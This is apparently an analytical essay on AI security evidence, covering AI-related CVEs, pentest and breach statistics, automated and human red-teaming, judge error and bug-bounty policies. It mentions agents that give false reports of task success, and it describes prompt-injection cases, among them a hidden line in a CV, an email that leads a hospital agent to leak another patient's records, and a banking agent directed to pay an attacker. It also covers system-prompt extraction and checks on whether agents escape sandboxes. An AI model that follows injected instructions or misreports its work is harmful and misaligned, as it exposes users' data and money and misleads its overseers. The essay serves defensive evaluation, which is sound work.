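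All 41 flaws had a patch, so a flaw can be specific to AI and still be one that developers can correct in the ordinary way. The vendors' argument tends to overlook this. Correcting such a flaw may be harder, however. Ma and colleagues had AI coding agents attempt the repairs, using 20 combinations of agent and model, and the agents succeeded less often than on conventional flaws. On average, 72.3% of their patches either stopped the attack but broke the software's normal functions, or kept those functions working but let the attack through. A calculation feature like Langroid's exists to evaluate what the model writes, so a developer can't simply turn off that evaluation.

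Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 entries from across the public CVE list, dated 2021 to 2025. The system classed 1.57% of them, or about 2,000, as relevant to AI. Two thirds of these were conventional flaws in software used for AI. The remaining third, 0.52% of all the entries sorted, were attacks on the AI itself. This category is so small that its share is very sensitive to sorting errors. If the system had wrongly placed one in 200 ordinary entries there, those errors would account for nearly all of it.

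The three studies arrive at very different shares because they count different things.

| Study | What it examined | What it counted as specific to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maugeri | About 2,000 AI-relevant CVEs | Attacks on the AI itself | 33% |
| Shifat and colleagues | 100 advisories, mostly for language-model software | Prompt injection plays a part | 18% |
| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 flaws in 230 components | The attack cannot work without a language model | 1.4% |

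Much of the difference comes from the middle column. The share of AI-specific flaws rises from 1.4% to 35% when only the 116 flaws that Ma and colleagues linked to language-model systems are counted. Still, AI-specific flaws are a minority in all three studies.

The security company Trend Micro counts many more AI-related flaws. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by its researchers Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, reports 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, which was 4.42% of that year's total and 34.6% more than in 2024. But its definition is very broad. Just over half of the 6,086 AI-related CVEs it counts since 2018 are in graphics chips and other hardware, including their drivers. A memory bug in a graphics driver affects people who play video games as well as companies that train models, and the chip maker fixes it with an ordinary update.

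In Trend's narrower categories, CVEs in agent software rose from 74 in 2024 to 263 in 2025. Another 95 appeared in servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. Over 60% of the flaws in MCP servers were injection flaws, mostly ways of getting a server to run an attacker's commands. New kinds of product are therefore repeating old mistakes as their developers rush to connect models to other systems.

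Any definition also leaves a counting problem, because text that can mislead every agent running on a particular model could count as one weakness or as thousands. The lists leave this unresolved and record mostly the places where a particular program lets the weakness cause damage. They are therefore a reasonable guide to how much conventional repair work AI products need, but a poor guide to how exposed those products are to prompt injection.

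### Which flaws attackers have used

Attackers use only a fraction of reported flaws. Expel, a company that monitors customers' networks for intruders, tracks more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products and says that 4.2% show evidence of exploitation, but this figure isn't reliable. It appears to be 33 flaws out of about 770 in ten selected tools, not the full 1,250. Expel lists three flaws for each of nine tools and six for the tenth, which looks more like a selection of the worst flaws than a complete count. It also counts demonstration code and forecasts of future attacks as evidence of exploitation.

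A better measure is CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. By late August 2026, Expel had found eleven AI-related entries on it, ten of them added that year. Six were in Langflow, a visual tool for building AI workflows. Expel attributes all six to Langflow running code or workflows without properly checking who made the request or what they were allowed to do.

Two more were in LiteLLM, which lets a program call models from many companies through one interface. One was a SQL injection, which CISA added to the list in May 2026. Expel advises using parameterised queries. Another entry, which Expel connects with LiteLLM, was malicious code planted in Trivy, a security scanner. None of these nine flaws, as Expel describes them, requires an attacker to mislead a model. The last two entries were in Ray and MLflow, which developers use to run and manage machine-learning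 work.

Conventional tools can also identify most of these flaws. Expel checked whether three widely used vulnerability scanners could identify the eleven, and found 94% coverage. The vendors' third premise is that conventional tools neither find the weaknesses of AI nor block attacks on them. This fails for the flaws in AI products that attackers are best known to have used, but it may still hold for weaknesses in models. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number and a clear remedy, so CISA would not list a weakness that nobody can patch, however often attackers used it.

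### What penetration testers find

Penetration testers examine finished products and can report anything they manage to exploit, whether or not the code is at fault. *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), by the research firm Cyentia Institute, analyzes data from more than 16,500 penetration tests, supplied by Cobalt, which sells such tests. Testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and language-model products as high risk, compared with 12% of findings in all tests. Customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test.

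Prompt injection made up 37.6% of the AI findings in Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), about twice its share of the GitHub advisories. Excessive agency made up 4%, a fifth of its share of the advisories. Prompt injection's share is most likely higher because someone hired to test an AI product will always try it and report it if it works, while an advisory requires a defective package. Excessive agency's share may be lower because the advisories include many toolkits for building agents, while the products Cobalt tests may include many simpler chatbots.

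In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's technology chief, Gunter Ollman, blames the low repair rate mainly on "issues within LLM models themselves, which security professionals often cannot fix directly". This fits the vendors' second premise, that developers cannot patch these weaknesses as they patch a bug. But a low repair rate is weak evidence for that premise, because companies also leave flaws open when a patch exists. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities they had from CISA's list, and the median time to do so was 43 days. The main obstacle there appears to be the number of patches rather than a lack of them. Verizon counts a vulnerability as fully fixed only when an organisation has patched every affected machine, so its 26% is not directly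 comparable with Cobalt's 38%.

A comparison within Cobalt's data supports Ollman better. Customers fixed 77.3% of the high-risk findings in APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data), about twice the 38% for AI. AI findings are evidently harder to deal with, perhaps because the customer rents the model and cannot change it, or because the customer's developers have less experience with AI. The 38% covers all high-risk AI findings, including ones with an ordinary fix, so it doesn't show how often customers fixed prompt injection.

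The median time to fix a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days to 36 over the same year. Cobalt argues that this is a good sign, because customers had fixed only the easy problems before and have now started on the difficult ones. That is plausible, because such a median normally leaves out unfixed findings and so can rise when a company fixes more of its hard cases.

Cobalt sells AI tests, so it has an interest in how people read these numbers. Its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) uses them to urge companies to treat AI testing as "a distinct discipline", separate from their existing tests of websites and APIs. The outside analysis makes the arithmetic more trustworthy, but Cobalt's testers decided what counted as high risk, and companies that pay for an AI test are not a random sample. Still, Cobalt describes AI risks as adding to the old ones, not replacing them, so a web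 application with a language model can be vulnerable to both SQL injection and prompt injection.

### What breached organisations report

Breach reports cover actual attacks, unlike flaws and test findings, which show what an attacker could do. Verizon's report is one of the largest collections, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Excluding accidents and misuse by insiders, 31% of them began with an attacker exploiting a software vulnerability, 16% with phishing and 13% with stolen passwords or other credentials. The report's key findings mention AI as a tool for attackers and as a place where employees send company data without permission, but not as a target. The data end before CISA added ten of the eleven AI flaws to its list, so this may have changed.

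IBM asks directly about attacks on AI in its latest survey, which the Ponemon Institute conducted among 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports that 21% of them had an incident involving their AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier. The 21% is a share of breached organisations, not of all companies. IBM's headline figure, that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", mostly covers a different kind of case, in which attackers used AI to impersonate people or write malware.

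According to IBM (2026), the most common causes of the attacks on AI were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud services (27%). Both are weaknesses in the systems around the model, and conventional security has methods for dealing with them.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations with an attack on their AI lacked proper access controls for it. The figure was 97% in the previous survey, and IBM (2025) put it in the headline of its press release. On its own, the percentage does not show that missing controls let the attackers in, because the share without them could be just as high among organisations whose AI was not attacked.

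In fact, 40% of all respondents said they used access controls on their AI models and data, which leaves about 60% without them. Assuming that both questions measured the same thing, one can work out roughly how many organisations fell into each group:

| | Reported an attack on AI | Did not report one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without access controls | 116 | 245 | 361 |
| With access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 |
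| Total | 126 | 476 | 602 |

On these numbers, 32% of organisations without access controls reported an attack on their AI, compared with 4% of those with them. If access controls caused the whole difference, they would be among the best protections a company could buy for its AI.

But the two questions probably measured different things. An organisation that has just suffered an attack is likely to decide that its controls were not "proper", while one that hasn't may consider similar controls good enough. Suppose that 20 of the 116 attacked organisations in the top row had controls but judged them inadequate afterwards. The rates would then be about 27% without controls and 12% with them, and the gap would shrink from eightfold to roughly twofold. Organisations that control access to their AI may also be more careful in other ways, or use AI less. IBM sells data-security products, which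 gives it a reason to stress the finding. The survey supports Lai and Spring's view that AI systems need conventional security first, but it can't show how many attacks better access control would have prevented.

Attacks on the model itself were expensive. Prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches of all kinds. Only model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, cost more, at $6.07 million. These averages must rest on few cases, since the survey includes only about 126 attacks on AI of every type. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes IBM's researchers as saying that such attacks expand the repair work "beyond technical recovery into trust and governance". Besides restoring damaged servers from backups, a company may have to work out which of the model's past answers and actions it can still rely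 on after a prompt injection.

### Attacks that nobody records

A survey can count only the attacks that respondents know about and are willing to admit. In Cobalt's survey of 450 security professionals, about one in five said their organisation had had a security incident involving a language model in the past year. Another 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer, so fewer than half said no. In IBM's 2025 survey, 8% of organisations did not know whether their AI had been compromised, according to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline* (2025).

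Respondents may also report incidents that were not attacks on AI. Cobalt attributes 44% of the incidents in its survey to "shadow AI", meaning employees' use of AI tools that their employer hasn't approved. Its example is a marketing manager who pastes confidential financial data into a public chatbot. This can do harm, but no attacker is involved, and neither a filter against prompt injection nor a better-trained model would prevent it. The survey figures could therefore overstate the number of attacks, though they could also understate it.

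Prompt injection is probably overrepresented among the missing cases. An intruder who breaks into a server often leaves traces that monitoring tools look for, such as an unfamiliar program or a login from an unusual place. An agent that follows a stranger's instructions uses its own account and permissions, so its actions can look like normal work. Someone who did notice would have no clear place to report it, since there may be no faulty package to name and the model developer's rules may not treat it as a security flaw. David C's recruiter, unaware of the hidden line in the CV, would have no incident to report to IBM or Cobalt, and the attack would never get a CVE number.

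## Automated red-teaming tools

A recruiter would never notice a hidden line in a CV, but can check beforehand whether the model is vulnerable by planting such lines in test CVs and watching what it does. Doing this by hand is slow, so vendors and AI companies offer tools that make hundreds or thousands of attempts and score the results. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), a paper from the vendor Dreadnode, lists Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's Garak, Promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval as the most widely adopted.

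### The loop

Most of these tools repeat the same five steps.

1. The buyer states what must not happen, for example that a shopping assistant must not give one customer's order history to another. Many tools also offer ready-made categories, such as privacy or misinformation.
2. The tool produces an attempt. It takes one from a library of stored attacks or has an attacking model write one.
3. The tool sends the attempt to the target, which is the model or product under test, and records the response. In longer tests, the attacking model reads the response and uses it to write the next attempt.
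4. A judge marks the response as a success or a failure for the attacker. The judge may be a simple rule, such as a search for phrases typical of a refusal, but it is often another language model.
5. The tool reports the attack success rate, usually for each category.

For *When Scanners Lie* (2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues spent less than $15 in model fees on a Garak scan of up to 1,800 attempts. At that price, a company can repeat the scan whenever its product changes.

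However, a buyer who relies on ready-made categories may get a misleading attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 requests that an earlier jailbreak study had written to break AI companies' usage policies. One request in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate without doing anything its developer forbids.

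### Why a conventional scanner can confirm a fix

A conventional vulnerability scanner does a narrower job with more certainty. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, describe one they built at the Chinese company Tencent for the software around AI models. It recognises a program from its responses to web requests, reads the version number, and checks both against 1,443 rules about known flaws in 75 products. Once the owner installs a patched version, the rule no longer matches, so a single rescan confirms the fix. Some findings are still guesses, because 87 of the rules have no version condition and the scanner reports those flaws whenever it recognises the program.

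An automated red-teaming tool cannot confirm a fix to a model this way, because an attack that works only some of the time may fail by chance. Suppose an attack works on one attempt in 20. The developer retrains the model, and the attack then fails 20 times in a row. If the retraining had changed nothing, this would still happen 36% of the time (0.95^20). It takes 59 failures in a row to bring that figure below 5%. Even then, the developer has tested only one attack, and a reworded version might still work.

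When either kind of tool draws its attacks from a library, it depends on what has already been catalogued. NVIDIA runs Garak as a highest-priority check before it releases a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave NVIDIA no credit for this under its criterion for open-ended red teaming by outsiders, because Garak collects known types of weakness and the criterion calls for experts who look for new ones.

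### What counts as proof at each layer

Yang and colleagues argue that no single method can test a whole AI product, because different flaws need different kinds of proof. They divide the product into four layers.

| Layer | Example of a flaw | What proves it | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A model server that strangers can use without a password | A known signature, such as a version number or an exposed file | Fixed rules |
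| Tools and protocols | A tool whose description hides instructions for the model | The meaning of the code or description | Review by a language model |
| Agent behaviour | An agent that gives a user someone else's data | What the running agent does | A conversation with the agent over several turns |
| Model | A model that too often fails to refuse under attack | A success rate over many attempts | Many attacks and a judge |

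They recommend the test that uses the fewest resources while still producing the necessary proof. Their four-layer scheme is a way of classifying flaws, not an experimental result, and their own tool covers all four layers. The scheme is still useful to buyers because it shows that an attack success rate describes only a small part of a product. A model could withstand every jailbreak in a library while its server was exposed to the internet. Finding the Langflow flaws that attackers have exploited, for example, requires a version check, because jailbreak attempts would not reveal them.

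At the agent layer, a tester can sometimes verify that an attack worked without relying on the judge's opinion. Yang and colleagues' tool puts a known string, called a canary token, at a web address that the tester controls and tries to get the agent to fetch that page. If the string appears in the agent's reply, the agent fetched the page. It is harder to show that an agent exceeded a user's authority, because the tester has to know what that user was entitled to see. At the model layer, the success rate usually depends entirely on the judge.

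### How often the judge is wrong

Erez and colleagues measured the judge's influence by scoring the same responses with different judges. They compared Garak's standard judges, which are mostly fixed rules, with a language model on about 23,000 responses from three target models. The two disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of those categories.

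The team then had a second language model check both judges in those 22 categories. It rated the standard judges correct 72% of the time and the first language model 89%. In a category called "Misleading", it rated the standard judge correct only 2% of the time. Switching to the language model in the few worst categories raised overall accuracy to 82% and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan. Switching in all 22 was slightly less accurate than switching in 17, because the standard judges' simple rules did better in four categories. The checking model agreed with a human, the paper's first author, on 93% of 200 responses, and most of its errors were failed attacks counted as successes.

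A harsher result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), for which people labelled 6,642 responses to attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four judges from the research literature did little better than guessing. But the researchers had kept only responses that yet another judge had already classed as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals. The finding therefore describes disputed cases and not accuracy over a whole scan. It is still worrying, because the flagged responses are the ones a buyer sees listed as successes. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

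Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate will on average be

t × a + f × (1 − a).

When real successes are rare, the judge's false positives can far outnumber the successes it correctly identifies. Suppose that 0.1% of attempts succeed, and that the judge recognises 90% of those but also flags 2% of the failures. The report will show a success rate of about 2.1%, and about 96% of the listed successes will actually be failures. A scan of 1,000 attempts would flag only about 21 responses, so a buyer can and should read them all.

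The same formula shows how a judge can make equally secure systems look different. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But the reported success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

### Why a second run gives a different number

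Models also vary in their answers to the same request. Developers control this variation with a setting called temperature, which makes the choice of each token more or less random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying when researchers repeated a request. The average rate was 7.8% at temperature 0, the least random setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single try gave the same verdict as repeated tries 92.5% of the time, and the paper recommends at least three tries per request.

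The reported success rate also depends on whether the tool counts attempts or goals. Many studies count a goal as achieved if any of several attempts succeeds, so persistence raises the rate, as described earlier. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from the earlier jailbreak study to Llama 2, an old Meta model, 50 times each at a very high temperature. They used no attack technique, yet 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The earlier study had tried each request once on the same model and reported 31%. Some of the gap may come from using a different judge, but most probably comes from the extra tries and the higher temperature. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the number of tries per goal.

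### Testing an agent instead of a bare model

A tester can judge an attack on a bare model from the text it produces, but an attack on an agent succeeds or fails in another system, such as a mailbox or a bank account, and the agent's report of what it did may be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models on telling agents' false reports of success from true ones. On one of the two benchmarks, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A program that inspects the affected system did better in *OpenComputer* (2026), agreeing with human verdicts on 113 of 120 computer tasks, compared with 95 for a language-model judge. Both studies used ordinary tasks rather than attacks, but a tester checking whether an agent sent an email faces the same problem.

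Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, used inspection programs of this kind to compare four red-teaming tools. They wrote 46 scenarios for ten open-source agent applications, including an email assistant, an online shop and a banking assistant. Each scenario specifies what the agent must not do and what the attacker can access, such as product reviews or invoices. They ran each tool three times on every scenario, restoring the application to the same starting state before each run so that one attack could not affect the next. After each run, a program searched records such as outgoing emails and transactions for the forbidden result, regardless of what the tool or the agent had reported.

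| Tool | Successful runs | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 of 138 (25.4%) | 15 of 46 |
| Dreadnode | 35 of 138 (25.4%) | 15 of 46 |
| Promptfoo | 35 of 138 (25.4%) | 14 of 46 |
| DeepTeam | 29 of 138 (21.0%) | 12 of 46 |
| All four together | 134 of 552 (24.3%) | 18 of 46 |

All four tools broke the same 12 of the 18 scenarios, so a buyer who already has one gains little from a second. Four other scenarios were each broken by only one tool, and in only one run, which may have been luck. Dreadnode was the fastest, averaging 68 seconds a run against 120 to 133 for the others, but much of its lead came from one application.

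No tool succeeded in any of the 14 banking, home automation and server management scenarios. The agents may have been secure against these attacks, or the tools may all miss the same weaknesses. All the tools used GPT models to write attacks, and each run allowed at most ten messages or one piece of planted content.

Two cases show that a failed attack can prove little. In one, the attacker tries to make an agent reveal a confidential company memo. Promptfoo failed in all three scored runs, but Zhou and colleagues describe another run in which it obtained all the protected details. In the other case, a banking assistant chose the attacker as the recipient of a payment and then asked the user to confirm. The test ended there, so no money moved and the run counted as a failure for the attacker, although a hurried customer might have confirmed the payment.

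The agents in these tests ran on small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the success rates don't apply to agents built on the strongest models of late 2026. The findings that the tools overlap and that negative results are weak evidence are more likely to apply.

### What a clean report proves

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 attempts on a product and reports no successes. Assume for the moment that the attempts are independent, that each has the same chance p of success, and that the judge misses nothing. The probability of a clean report is then (1 − p)^1000. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this probability to 5%:

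(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

The buyer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%. That limit still allows up to about 3,000 successes in a million such attempts. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the tool would have to make about three million attempts without a success.

The assumptions are also generous. If the judge recognises only 70% of real successes, the limit rises to 0.43%, or about 4,300 successes in a million attempts. Repetition in the library can raise it much more. If the 1,000 attempts consist of 20 ideas, each in 50 wordings, and all wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the tool has made only 20 independent attempts and the limit is about 14%.

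Most importantly, the limit applies only to attacks like the ones the tool tried. A stronger attacker may do far better, as Gray Swan's did against Opus 5. Public test sets also miss many kinds of attack. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorted attacks into 24 combinations of target and technique and found that six public benchmarks had no standard test for at least 18 of them. Private test suites may cover some of the missing combinations.

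Running more attacks of the same kind is cheap. By Zhou and colleagues' figures, a PyRIT run costs between half a cent and two cents in model fees. Getting a variety of attacks is harder, so when a vendor reports finding no vulnerabilities, a buyer should ask how many kinds of attack it tried before asking how many attempts it made.

### The objection that these tools always find something

Sander Schulhoff runs HackAPrompt, a prompt-injection competition that has collected more than 600,000 attacks. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff argues that most buyers learn nothing new from automated red teaming, because every current language model is vulnerable and the tools "will always, always find" prompts that cause bad behaviour. Schulhoff also describes how vendors can use the results as a sales pitch, but acknowledges that this account is partly speculative. A vendor runs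 its tool on a company's model, alarms the head of security with the output, and then sells the company a filter.

Schulhoff adds that most of the failures don't matter to the companies that pay to find them. If a chatbot has no access to tools or private data, a user who tricks it into writing something harmful could have got the same text from another model. The company that deployed the chatbot can't prevent that, though the lab that trained the model may be able to. Schulhoff has a stake in the argument too, since HackAPrompt sells red-teaming and Schulhoff teaches courses in it.

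The word "always" is too strong, since Zhou and colleagues' four tools failed in 28 of 46 scenarios, even against small models. Schulhoff's point holds best when any harmful text counts as a success, as in many stock libraries. It is weaker when the buyer names a specific action the agent must not take, because the result is then not known in advance.

Changes in an attack success rate can be informative even if the rate never reaches zero. A company that is choosing between two models, or has rewritten its instructions to one, can run the same attacks on both versions. The comparison is fair only if the goals, the number of tries and the rule for counting successes are the same, and the judge is about equally accurate on both. The test must also be large enough. An increase from 10 successes in 1,000 attempts to 20 in 1,000 doubles the rate but just misses the usual threshold for statistical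 significance. A scan of 100 attempts would detect only a very large change.

Rerunning attacks that worked in the past helps catch regressions, which are old faults that return after a change. Developers of ordinary software keep tests for the same reason. But a team may adjust its product until the stored attacks fail, then wrongly treat that result as evidence that the product will resist new ones.

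The most valuable use of these tools is testing "the interaction layer between AI models and software", as Schulhoff recommends. An agent may have permissions it doesn't need there, or run code without isolation. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish measurement from red teaming as an "existence proof". A single verified payment to an attacker proves that such a payment is possible, so the buyer doesn't need an accurate success rate. The owner can then change the payment system to reject any recipient the customer hasn't approved. Because that fix is in ordinary code, the owner can test it by sending the system a forbidden payment directly, without persuading a model to ask for one.

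## Human red teams and bug bounties for AI

A test suite of known attacks can miss a new version of an old one. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* describes a team that launched a chatbot whose one rule was never to reveal its internal instructions. The team had tested it against known jailbreaks, but two days after launch a user extracted the instructions with a variation the tests didn't include. Companies pay people to find such variations first, either by hiring a red team for a fixed project or by running a bug bounty like the one that alerted Meta to the React flaw.

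### Testing a model before release

A conventional red team and its client begin by agreeing on rules of engagement. These set out which systems the testers may attack, what kind of attacker they will imitate, what they must leave alone, and who may publish the findings. Sinha and colleagues recommend that the client also give reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith, and that the testers keep to the client's goals and report what they find.

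An AI lab needs the same agreement but has more to settle. Suppose a lab wants to know whether its next model would help someone make a biological weapon. It first has to decide whether testers will attack the model without its filters or the product with its filters on. The first test shows what would happen if the filters failed, and the second shows what the public could get from the product.

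The lab also has to define success. A fluent answer about viruses may look alarming but be useless, so the testers need a fixed set of questions and someone who can recognise a dangerous answer. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting chemists or virologists for work on weapons, and psychologists for work on psychological harm. They also advise red teams to limit their members' exposure to disturbing material and offer them support afterwards.

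The testers then try to get the answers, changing their approach after each refusal. A useful report gives the exact prompts and replies, the number of attempts each attack took, and the experts' view of how harmful the results were. In response, the lab can train the model further or add a filter. The retest should include new attacks as well as the reported ones, because the model may have learned to refuse only the wording in the report.

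Testing an agent also requires somewhere it can misbehave without doing damage. Gray Swan, whose attacks Anthropic uses in its system cards, builds simulated environments for this. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company and outside testers first check whether an agent could escape these environments. During a test, Gray Swan watches for signs that the agent has found an unknown flaw and broken out. It also runs private contests for labs, in which vetted participants who have signed non-disclosure agreements sometimes attack models without guardrails.

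### Alice, before and after a release

Alice, an Israeli company formerly called ActiveFence, tests models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere. It spent eight years cataloguing the worst material on the internet, according to *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026). This gives its testers a record of how people abuse online services, which a team of software specialists would usually lack.

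Before a lab releases a model, Alice's researchers send it malicious prompts and give it tasks to do as an agent. They look for jailbreaks, prompt injection and any other behaviour the lab didn't intend. After the release, the customers are companies that use the model. They add their own policies to the lab's safeguards, then run simulated attacks to look for data leaks and breaches of the rules they must follow.

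In August 2026, Alice announced that it had raised $140 million in a round led by the investment firm Apax Digital, bringing its total funding to $280 million. The announcement did not include a valuation, but Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told Bloomberg that the round valued the company at close to $1 billion. Israeli newspapers put the figure at $700 million to $800 million. The investors reportedly included SentinelOne, a security company that sells to some of the same customers.

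The round shows that investors expect demand for this work, but not how well Alice does it. Schwartz declined to tell Bloomberg which models the company had tested, citing confidentiality. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of 22 practitioners, notes that red teaming in industry often takes place in proprietary or confidential settings. Anthropic's system cards are a partial exception, since they give success rates for Gray Swan's attacks. A company choosing between red teams usually has less information, and could ask each one for a past report with the client's details removed.

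### Testing a company's agent

Suppose a hospital has built an agent on a model rented from an AI lab, and the agent reads patients' emails and schedules, moves and cancels appointments. The rules of engagement would cover the mailbox, the agent, the booking system and the accounts that connect them. They would exclude the AI lab's servers, because the hospital has no right to authorize attacks on them. The testers would work on a copy of the system filled with invented patients, and the hospital would specify what must not happen, such as one patient learning about another's appointment.

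The testers start as they would with any other software, by finding out which tools the agent can use and with what permissions. They might discover that the booking system returns any record the agent requests, without checking which patient the request is for. They then write an email that gets the agent to look up someone else's appointment and include it in the reply. The attack works only if the model can be misled and the booking system doesn't check permissions. A tester who looked only at the model might report the misleading email and miss the booking system, which is the better place for a fix.

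The best fix is for the booking system to release only the records of the patient who sent the email, and the testers can check this without involving the model. They should also repeat the email attack in many versions to see what a misled agent can still do. NVISO makes a similar distinction in its article, saying that traditional tests still work on the software around a model, such as login checks and request limits. For the model itself, testers can't compare each answer with a single correct one, so they have to check that its behaviour stays within set bounds.

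Red-teaming a hospital's AI system requires a penetration tester who also understands language models and someone from the hospital who knows which staff and patients may see which records, but it rarely requires a scientific specialist such as a virologist.

Agents have also changed the skills needed to test the models themselves. In Gray Swan's first public contest, in September 2024, most AI products were chatbots, and skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the most resistant models within about a day. The best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. To attack an agent, a tester may have to plant text on a website or in a forum that the agent will read, and set up the environment for the attack. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this, but he still thinks a non-technical undergraduate could become competent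 without years of experience.

Gray Swan has an interest in attracting recruits, since it invites the best contestants to work on its paid projects. Its October 2026 contest offered $300,000 in prizes for prompt injection, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

### Whether AI red teams should join conventional ones

The hospital's testers combined two traditions that have developed largely apart. Sinha and colleagues base their comparison on an earlier review, by many of the same researchers, of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. None of the AI papers reported any of these four stages of a conventional engagement:

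- agreeing on scope and goals in advance
- scanning the system for ways in
- analysing which weaknesses matter most
- exploiting a flaw in ordinary software.

All 99 reported an attack on an AI component, which none of the 69 conventional papers did.

Part of this contrast comes from how papers are classified, because a paper usually counts as AI red teaming because it describes attacks on a model. Papers are also an imperfect guide to paid work. Cobalt's penetration testers often report prompt injection, so at least some conventional testers attack AI components. The missing stages are stronger evidence of a real gap, because a team that attacks a model could also scan the server the model runs on.

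Sinha and colleagues want the two kinds of team to merge. Their main argument is that attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether it runs through a model or through ordinary software, so a team that tests only one of these is not imitating a real attacker. They make a similar criticism of jailbreak researchers who never ask whether an attacker could find the same information with a web search.

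Sinha and colleagues also argue that extending conventional red teaming would be quicker and cheaper than building new institutions. Conventional teams already have rules of engagement, shared tools and procedures for disclosing flaws, and they have adapted before, to the internet, cloud services and connected devices. AI companies have suffered from the lack of disclosure procedures. Researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and reported it to the company, which fixed it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

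People who prefer separate institutions argue that AI is fundamentally different from software, so each field should concentrate on its own problems. Some propose new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bounties with different rules. They also worry that conventional procedures would impose the wrong structure on a quickly changing field. For this last argument, Sinha and colleagues cite a blog post from TrojAI, a company that sells AI security.

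Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, attackers exploit them together. Components that are secure separately can be vulnerable in combination, and a system with some insecure components can still be secure if it has the right controls.

This reply is convincing for a company's agent, where a single attack may depend on both the model and the software around it. It is less convincing for a lab testing whether a model would help with a biological weapon, because scanning servers would add little to that test. The lab's servers need testing too, but a different team can do it. OpenAI has hired the security firm SpecterOps to simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems, according to Abdullahi in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*.

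### Which flaws AI companies accept

A red team works for one client for a limited time. Bug bounties let far more people look for flaws, but only the kinds that a company has agreed to accept. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the published policies of 264 companies that build AI products.

A review of 264 companies found no way to report a flaw at 96 of them, or 36%. Another 21, or 8%, gave little more than a contact address, 16% accepted reports but didn't pay for them, and the remaining 40% ran bounties. Among companies that train models, only 8% lacked a way to report flaws. Only 48 of the 264 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws.

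The companies that did mention them treated some types very differently from others. The table shows how many times policies explicitly included or excluded each type.

| Type of flaw | Included | Excluded | Share included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
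| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 71% figure for prompt injection leaves out every company that didn't mention it. The ten policies that included prompt injection are from less than 4% of the 264 companies. With such small numbers, a few policies can also change the percentages a lot. If two of the ten had excluded prompt injection instead, the share would have been 57%.

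A company that doesn't mention prompt injection in its policy may still accept reports of it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy, but it has patched a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. A researcher can't tell from such a policy whether a report will be welcome.

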